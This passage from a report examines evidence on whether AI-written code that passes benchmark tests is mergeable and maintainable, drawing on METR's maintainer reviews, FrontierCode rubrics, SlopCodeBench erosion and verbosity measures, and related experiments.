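None of the 15 attempts could be merged without changes, and each had at least three of the five failures. The staff estimated that the four passing attempts needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task. This estimate is rough because the staff had not written the original patches and were judging the attempts by comparing them with those patches.

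One task shows the kind of decision the tests left open. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting a visible character, such as an emoji stored as several codes. The agent's version first checks that each argument has the right type, while the human version does not. None of the 26 tests passes an argument of the wrong type, so both versions get the same result on this point. To judge whether the checks belong, a reviewer has to know whether functions in this part of the library normally check their arguments.

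Automatic checks can catch some of these failures, though. A linter or type checker can find most errors in the fourth row within seconds, and an agent can correct them before it submits its work. It usually takes a reader to spot documentation problems and verbose code.

Four passing attempts are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all passing attempts were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards, and METR notes that many other projects have lower standards. Quality failures were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed, which may be the more interesting result. If that held in a larger sample, it would count against the idea that systems that pass more tests also write more maintainable code.

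### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their own projects. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By the study's counts, 265 of the AI-written patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were a sample of those that had failed.

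The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the state before each fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, and no batch contained two patches for the same issue. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because it had not prompted the agents to write proper ones. Both decisions favoured the AI patches. In the August study, every passing attempt had too few tests.

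The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, or about 32 patches.

Most of this disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often two current maintainers of the same project would disagree about the same code.

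### Adjusting for disagreement

If maintainers turn down a third of merged human code, a raw acceptance rate makes AI patches look worse than they are. METR therefore divided it by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

For a model with 34% of its patches accepted, this gives 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. Test results need no such adjustment, because every human patch passes the benchmark's tests by construction. If the same model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, the gap between its pass rate and its acceptance rate is 26 percentage points before the adjustment and 10 after it.

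Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it (standard error 2.7). So a little under a third of the raw gap comes from strictness that the maintainers also applied to human code.

If each model attempted all 95 issues, the published counts imply that roughly 56% of attempts passed the tests. Subtracting the raw gap leaves about 21% that maintainers accepted. That is around 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. This fits METR's summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

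The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a mergeable patch but never accept an unmergeable one. If they accepted 10% of the unmergeable ones, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to 41% mergeable patches, not 50%. The adjusted rate could also be too low. The human patches were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. In that case, the true human rate is below 68%, and the AI rate needs a larger upward correction.

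The sample of 47 human patches is also small. Sampling error could put the human acceptance rate between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 18 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so it does not disappear under any of these assumptions.

METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. Most human patches met this standard, so disagreements over finishing touches can't explain much of the difference.

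The main results also assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch that the tests had rejected for only one issue. The audits in the previous section suggested that overly strict tests are much more common. One in 27 is likely to be too low, because reviewers who reject a third of merged human code would probably reject some correct patches in this sample too. Adjusting the results for the observed rate made little difference to the gap.

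### Why the maintainers rejected patches

For each rejection, the maintainers chose between three main reasons: the patch did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR publishes the shares only as a chart without figures, but it describes how they differ between models:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What METR reports about the reviews |
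|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests with faulty core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many failures now concerned only quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |
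| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |

The last three models passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, yet the maintainers saw clear differences in the quality of their code. Quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while test results barely changed. On this evidence, test results can rank models that differ greatly in ability, but they may miss differences in quality between models of similar ability.

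In the August study, one of the four passing attempts had a functional fault and the other three had only quality problems. For the March study, a rough estimate of the split between functional and quality rejections can be drawn from audits, which found that between 7.6% and 26.8% of passing SWE-bench Verified patches were wrong. The maintainers rejected about 63% of passing patches. If the audits' rates apply here, wrong behaviour would account for between an eighth and two-fifths of the rejections, and quality for most of the rest. The audits covered other systems and used other standards of proof, so the true share could lie outside this range.

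Stronger tests could remove the functional part of the gap but would do little about the rest, which includes both serious and trivial faults. Under METR's categories, a function that nobody can follow and a variable name that breaks a local rule both count as poor quality.

### Whether the gap is growing

The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Without GPT-5, which did not set a new record on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed over time in scikit-learn and widened in Sphinx.

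The gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers accept can widen without the passing patches getting worse. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 80% would double the gap from 20 to 40 percentage points.

METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the human patches in the comparison were finished versions. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. However, a maintainer has to spend time writing the comments needed for a revision, and a benchmark score measures a single attempt.

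The reviews also differed from ordinary ones because the old copies of the projects could not run continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and linters on every submission. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests, but they had to judge everything else by reading. The study covers only three projects, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 24-point gap may not describe current systems.

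The two studies also differed in the size of the changes. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average in the March sample and more than 500 in the August study. Maintainers accepted over a third of the passing AI patches in the March sample, while METR staff accepted none of four in the August study. This is consistent with larger changes giving reviewers more to object to, but the studies also used different reviewers, projects and requirements.

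### Turning a maintainer's standards into a benchmark

Asking maintainers to read hundreds of patches each time a new model appears is impractical, so Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards once for its benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers created tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's general guidelines but has to infer other expectations from the existing code.

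Each task has a rubric, a list of written criteria that the grading system scores separately. A blocking criterion covers something that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result, slow code or edits to unrelated files. A non-blocking criterion covers things like readability, which might only earn a comment. The score of an attempt is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocking criterion, and otherwise the weighted share of criteria that it meets

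A rubric for the calendar bug might block any patch that leaves `merge_ranges` faulty and give clear names 20% of the weight. A patch that repairs the function but uses confusing names would score 80%. The patch that leaves the function unchanged and recalculates the busy periods on the display page would score 0, however tidy it was.

Lu, Pan and colleagues use six types of grader:

| Grader | How it works | Example from the calendar |
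|---|---|---|
| Classical | Runs hidden tests on the patch | Rejects a patch that still shows a colleague as free during a trip |
| Command | Runs a command, such as a build or a linter, and checks that it reports no error | Rejects badly formatted code |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail | Rejects a new test that passes with or without the fix |
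| Adaptive classical | A language model adjusts the tests or the code so that names and other details match, then the tests run | Accepts a correct `reserve` method although the tests call `book_room` |
| Scope | Limits the files and the number of lines that a patch may change; a language model can also check where an edit belongs | Rejects a bug fix that also rewrites the login page |
| Prompt | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion | Rejects a second copy of the merging code |

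Several of these graders turn part of a reviewer's judgment into an automatic check. Once the author has set it up, a grader can enforce a limit on changed lines or run the agent's tests on the old code without further human judgment. These graders are some of the best evidence that automatic checks can cover more of what makes code mergeable than the usual hidden tests do.

Each grader can make mistakes, however. The reverse-classical grader would accept a new test that fails on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that only the patch adds. A language model that adjusts the agent's code to fit the tests could also repair a real mistake. A scope limit depends on its author's idea of how large the fix should be, and might rule out a broader change that would be better for the project.

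To find such weaknesses, each task's author checks for false passes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and for false fails by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference and seeing whether the rubric rejects it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality so that the reviewers can check whether the scores rank them correctly.

### Two patches with the same output

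One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always prints it to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use for warnings. The agent must use this function for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines, and Lu, Pan and colleagues show two ways to handle them. With shortened messages, they look like this:

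```cpp
// Meets the blocking criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Some links may stop working.\n";

// Fails it
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Some links may stop working.\n";
```

The second version sends its second line directly to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++). Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's present behaviour can distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed the task.

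The maintainer's objection concerns a later change. Suppose the project edits `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file. The first version would then send the whole message to the file, while the second would send only the first line there and still print the rest on the screen. Although the difference here fits into two lines, the two designs, like those of Parnas's index program, differ in how many places a programmer must edit when a decision changes.

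The penalty is still open to question. The task description asks for a function that handles all warnings, so a careful reader could infer that no part of a warning should bypass it. But because the criterion is blocking, the patch gets the same score as one that does nothing, even though a reviewer could ask for the correction in one sentence and an agent could make it in seconds.

### The scores in three versions

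When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Lu, Pan and colleagues emphasised this subset, which they call Diamond, but they also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

If each score is a plain average over tasks, these figures imply that Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% score covers only the third of the benchmark that its makers selected for difficulty, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical patch would be mergeable. Even on those tasks, the share of mergeable patches must be at least as high as the score, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others.

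Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, which reports results on the 100-task and 150-task sets. Models may use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution. Different models run in different agent programs, such as Claude Code or Codex, so a score reflects the program as well as the model.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in October. They come from 55% more projects and include security fixes and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions:

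| Model | Rank and score on version 1.1 | Rank and score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st (54.6%) | 1st (45.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2nd (53.3%) | 2nd (42.8%) |
| SWE-2 | 3rd (50.0%) | 6th (23.9%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 4th (47.6%) | 3rd (28.6%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5th (47.5%) | 4th (26.3%) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 6th (47.0%) | 5th (24.3%) |
| Kimi K3 | 7th (44.2%) | 8th (17.7%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8th (43.9%) | 7th (19.3%) |

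Comparing scores across versions doesn't measure progress, because the tasks and the criteria both changed. The number of blocking criteria alone can have a large effect on scores. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, which is like going from seven to ten per task. If a patch had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting them all would fall from 70% to 60%.

Comparing models within a version is safer than comparing them across versions. The eight models score within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 and within 28 on version 2.0, so the newer tasks separate them better. The best model scores less than half of the available points on version 2.0.

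Part of that loss concerns function rather than style. Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning unstated but correct behaviour that an agent can infer from the task and the existing code. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program that also exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Ordinary tests could check for the second fix if somebody thought to include it. A low FrontierCode score therefore does not by itself show that code is hard to maintain.

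FrontierCode deliberately leaves requirements unstated, which probably also explains much of the contrast between its results and Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where tasks are fully specified. Cognition agrees that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. The two results suggest that current systems can build nearly anything that someone describes in full, but are much less reliable at working out what a project's maintainers would want.

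### How much weight the scores can bear

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent and benefits if customers believe that ordinary benchmarks miss what matters and that its own researchers can measure it. Its model SWE-2 is also in the ranking. The latest table shows little sign of favouritism, since SWE-2 came third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

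Lu, Pan and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This is a sensible precaution after what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading, including whether the blocking criteria are fair. The `LOG_WARNING()` task is open to debate only because Cognition published it.

The claimed accuracy is hard to assess for the same reason. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ, since a benchmark could satisfy the first just by rejecting more patches, whether or not they were correct.

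When METR had maintainers review human patches that their own projects had merged, they rejected about a third. This raises a further doubt about FrontierCode's rubrics. Each rubric is based largely on one maintainer's judgment, refined with Cognition's reviewers, and another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blocking criteria. Written criteria make the grading consistent across models, even if other maintainers would disagree with them.

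The rubrics may also be stricter than the projects' own standards. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. These differences make the reference solutions better, but they also suggest that some patches maintainers accepted would lose points or fail outright. A score for the original human patches, like METR's 68%, would show how much of the shortfall from 100% is specific to AI.

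Both METR and Cognition rely on experienced people's judgment of what will cause trouble later. The maintainer who blocks the second version of the warning code expects somebody to change `LOG_WARNING()` one day and overlook the lines that bypass it. METR says these standards might matter less when AI systems do the maintenance, since they type faster and can keep track of more of a program at once. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because good structure and documentation become more useful as a project grows.

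## Controlled experiments on whether passing code stays easy to change

The most direct way to check whether a design will be hard to change is to change it. An experimenter could give comparable programmers either the calendar with one date module or the one with twenty copies of the merging code, ask them to add hourly booking, and record how long they take and what they break.

This is slow and expensive, and the result depends on which change the experimenter picks. A request for a new colour scheme, for example, wouldn't reveal any difference between the two calendars. Most recent experiments therefore either have AI agents make the later changes or measure the structure of the code without changing it.

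### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 AI models build 36 programs in stages. Each program has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the model starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of how it wrote that code.

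One task is to build a program that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires text searches in Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

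The specifications describe only commands, inputs and outputs. They leave the choice of files, classes and functions to the agent, unlike most of the whole-program benchmarks described earlier. The agent never has access to the tests or its scores.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires the program to pass the tests for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated score excludes the earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. Its isolated score was 28.1% and its core score 66.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any program.

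The strict score is a poor measure of design, because one small mistake at the second checkpoint can make the agent fail every later checkpoint. The difference between the core and isolated scores comes from edge cases and error handling, some of which the agent has to infer. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the tests themselves and revised unclear ones after trial runs, but they report no scores for human programmers. Some of the failures may be false fails like those audits found in other benchmarks.

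### Erosion and verbosity

The more informative results are about how the code changes between checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues measure these changes in two ways, neither of which uses the tests.

The first, structural erosion, records how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function: one, plus one for each decision such as an `if` or a loop. Each function f gets a "mass":

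mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a small version of the calendar has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_entries` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| `format_period` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `show_page` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only `show_page` exceeds the limit of 10, so erosion is 72 / 90 = 0.80. If `show_page` had two fewer decisions, its CC would be exactly 10 and erosion would be 0. The measure can therefore change abruptly in a program with few functions, though it changes more gradually in a large one.

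The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A set of 137 search patterns flags the wasteful lines, such as code that rebuilds a list without changing it. If a 100-line program has 15 flagged lines and 20 duplicated lines, and 5 of those lines are both, its verbosity is (15 + 20 − 5) / 100 = 0.30.

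Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a program for managing shared resources, Claude Opus 4.7 kept extending the function that reads the user's commands. Over eight checkpoints, the function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, increasing its mass about 18-fold. The final version handles seven command-line options with seven copies of the same pair of branches, so changing how the program reads options would require editing all seven.

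Code gets worse in different ways depending on the model. Orlanski wrote in a blog post that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to copy and paste, while GPT-5.3 Codex adds too many layers of abstraction. The verbosity measure should detect copied code more reliably than excess abstraction.

### Human projects as a yardstick

Programs also tend to get messier when people maintain them, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

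| | AI agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

By these measures, agents write worse code than people, and their code gets worse faster. But most of the gap exists before any requirement has changed. An average run has between five and six checkpoints, so at the typical rate its erosion rises by about 0.12 from start to finish, while the gap between agents and human projects is 0.34.

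The last two rows are also hard to compare because a step for an agent is a substantial new feature, while a step for a human project is the distance between two sampled commits, which could be a day's work or a year's. The human projects were also maintained, often mature code, while the agents were writing new command-line tools and small services. Size and popularity don't seem to explain the gap, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had almost the same averages as famous ones. Still, a fair comparison would need human programmers to work through the same checkpoints.

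### Asking for clean code

The agents in the main experiment were told only to solve the task. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for good practice: group related functions into files, avoid huge functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions, and leave out needless checks and comments. They ran it on three of the stronger models:

| Model | Erosion, plain → quality prompt | Verbosity | Strict score | Cost per checkpoint |
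|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The quality prompt lowered both measures from the first checkpoint on, but in most cases the code then got worse about as fast as it did without the prompt. Across the prompts, the measures rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints with the quality prompt. A second prompt, which asked the agent to plan before writing, had a similar but weaker effect.

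Orlanski and colleagues emphasise the unchanged rate of decline, but the levels of erosion and verbosity deserve as much attention. With one paragraph of instructions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had lower average erosion than the human projects and only slightly higher verbosity. So a large part of the gap between agents and humans reflects what the agents were asked for, at least over runs this short. At a constant rate of decline, code that starts out better would take longer to get as bad as code written without the instructions, but it might still do so in a program with fifty checkpoints.

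The prompt also describes much of what the two measures penalise. An agent could follow the prompt and lower its scores without making the code easier to change.

### Later models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, with results for newer models. The effort column shows how much reasoning each model was set to do.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
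|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
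| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The best strict score has risen from 29 to 32 of 196 checkpoints, while the same generation of models has nearly reached a perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Either models have improved very little at this kind of work, or many of the remaining tests reject reasonable solutions. An audit of the failures would help determine which.

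Verbosity has improved more than erosion. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra scores below the human average of 0.19 for verbosity, if Snorkel AI still computes the measure as the paper did. No model in the table has reached the human average for erosion, though more effort lowers it for both models that appear twice. The leaderboard gives only averages over whole runs, so it can't show whether newer models' code declines more slowly. It also includes some of the paper's quality-prompt runs without labelling them, so the newer rows may not all come from the plain prompt.

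### Following a real project's history

SlopCodeBench programs start from scratch, but most maintenance work happens in existing code. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The later version comes on average 233 days and 71 commits after the earlier one. An agent receives the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests.

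In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, without saying how to implement them. A "programmer" agent then edits the code, and the tests run again. Normally the same model plays both roles.

If n(c) is the number of tests that code c passes, Chen and colleagues measure progress as

a(c) = (n(c) − n(start)) / (n(target) − n(start)) if c passes at least as many tests as the starting version

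a(c) = (n(c) − n(start)) / n(start) if it passes fewer

Suppose the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. Code that passes 130 scores 0.6, and code that passes 90 scores −0.1. The final result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count more. Chen and colleagues reason that an agent taking shortcuts will do well at first and then struggle with its own code.

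Among 20 models from eight providers, newer models always beat older ones from the same provider, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. This supports the hope that better models will also be better maintainers. However, EvoScore can't separate code quality from the agent's skill, so a stronger model would score higher even if it left the code in the same state as a weaker one. Giving one model's half-finished code to another would separate the two, but the experiment did not include this. Agents also do the easy requirements first, so progress would slow in later rounds even if the code stayed easy to change.

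Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, meaning a change that breaks a test that used to pass. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half. This standard is demanding because an agent with a 93% chance of avoiding a regression in each round would get through all 20 rounds without one only about a quarter of the time. Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break something. Agents were not allowed to run tests during a round, whereas in ordinary work they would see most of these regressions at once and repair them.

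Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

In both of these experiments, it is hard to tell which design decision caused a later problem. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects, each built to test a single decision. Every task has at least two working solutions, one of which takes a shortcut that Zhu and colleagues consider bad for maintenance. Hidden functional tests check the behaviour, and a separate structural check looks for the shortcut.

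In the simplest task, the agent extends an `add` function to more types of number over three steps. It could write one function per type, or a template that covers them all:

```cpp
// Shortcut: another copy for every type
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }

// Preferred: one definition
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
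```

Both versions pass the functional tests, but the structural check rejects the first. Another task adds a short text form for filters, such as `status=open`, to a program that already has code for validating filters. The check rejects solutions that validate the values a second time instead of passing them to the existing code.

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and set-up, the newest of which used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they solved 36.2% of the tasks, and the best two solved 57.1%. The success rate was 53.5% on the ten single-step tasks and 20.6% on the eleven with several steps. The hardest category was dependency control, which means keeping a module from relying on parts of the program it doesn't need. Only 2 of 46 attempts in this category succeeded.

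However, the agents could not compile or run their code, and most of the failed solutions did not build or did not pass the functional tests. Zhu and colleagues report that 64 of 483 attempts passed the functional tests and failed only the structural check, but the task-by-task counts in the same paper add up to 32. Another 175 attempts passed both, so the structural check rejected between 15% and 27% of the solutions that worked.

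Even that share is reliable only if the checks are. They search for particular pieces of text, such as the name of a C++ function that converts text to numbers, so they could reject a good solution that contains one. Some of the judgments are also debatable, since four one-line versions of `add` are easy to read and adding a fifth takes seconds. The projects are too small for the predicted extra effort to appear. Agents that wrote separate versions of `add` extended them over three steps and still passed. The checks show that agents often overlook a structure that the checks' authors had planned, which is useful to know, but they don't measure the effort a change takes.

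### Older and newer models on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues asked whether newer models write better patches, in addition to more that pass. Because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need messier patches, they compared each pair of models only on SWE-bench Lite tasks that both had solved. This left 71 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 56 for DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.2.

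Neither the Claude nor the DeepSeek family showed a consistent gain. The typical difference between the older and newer models' patches was zero on both CodeQL and CodeScene, and no difference in these static-analysis results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The newer models' patches used more memory during the tests, about 2% more for Claude and 0.2% for DeepSeek. Sun and colleagues note that these increases are close to the variation between repeated runs of the same patch.

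The experiment had little chance of finding an improvement. The median patch changed only 3 to 6.5 lines, depending on the model, which leaves little room for good or bad design. CodeQL gave identical results for 66 of the 71 Claude pairs. With only five differing pairs, the statistical test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance even if all five had favoured the newer model. The project and its tests, which are the same for both patches, probably use most of the memory and processor time.

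The method also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model solved, where its advantage might be greatest. The result is therefore compatible with Kadam's finding, covered in a later section, that maintainability rises with model capability. It is also compatible with the differences in quality that METR's maintainers saw between models with similar test results, since an experienced reader of a short patch can notice differences that neither tool records.

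### Other developers take over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, other developers received randomly assigned code from the first phase and extended it without AI help.

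The AI assistants saved time in the first phase, about 30% at the median. In the second phase, the developers who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly either. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to measuring maintainability, because the experimenters timed people changing code they had not written. The result is evidence against the claim that code written with AI help is generally harder to work with.

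The experiment doesn't settle whether passing code written by autonomous agents stays easy to change. The developers in the first phase could read, correct or discard whatever the assistant suggested, so their code had already had a kind of review. They added one feature to one modest application, so problems couldn't build up over a long series of changes. Programmers also differ greatly in speed, which makes it difficult to rule out a moderate effect even with 151 participants.

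### Whether the measures predict the cost of change

Erosion, verbosity and code health matter only if code that scores badly is harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this, in an appendix. They correlated each measure at one checkpoint with what happened at the next:

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with the next pass rate | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost |
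|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Total lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint. If the correlations are ordinary linear ones, erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost, while the number of lines accounts for 25%. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula with different limits and weights, and none did much better.

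The quality prompt provides a second test of whether erosion makes code harder to extend. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion by more than half, so if erosion has that effect, later checkpoints should have become easier or cheaper. Instead, the strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% and the cost rose by 11%. A large drop in measured erosion can therefore bring no visible benefit over a handful of checkpoints. This doesn't show that clean code is useless, since the prompt may have distracted the agent from edge cases or made it spend more on tidying up.

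Different tools also give conflicting results on the same code, so a study's choice of tool can affect whether human or AI code looks better. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, CodeQL rated 50.5% of the human reference patches as making the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the AI patches. With CodeScene, the figures were 19.6% for human patches and 16% to 26% for AI patches. Chen and colleagues compared successful solutions from 20 AI models with the human versions. On Pylint, which mostly checks conventions such as naming and line length, 15 of the models scored better than the humans. All 20 scored worse than the humans on the maintainability index, a formula based partly on complexity.

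Some duplication is also deliberate. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Changing all of them takes a lot of work, but a programmer can change one without affecting the rest. Erosion and verbosity also might not detect the weakness of Parnas's first index program, whose short, simple modules all depend on one data format.

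The measures may still be useful. The correlations describe AI agents working on small programs, which an agent can read in full before each change. A tangled function may raise the cost of a change much more when the program is too large to read in full, or when the next programmer is a person. Verbosity also adds lines, and the number of lines was the best predictor of cost. But a program also gets longer because it does more, so this correlation doesn't show that trimming the code would make the next change cheaper.

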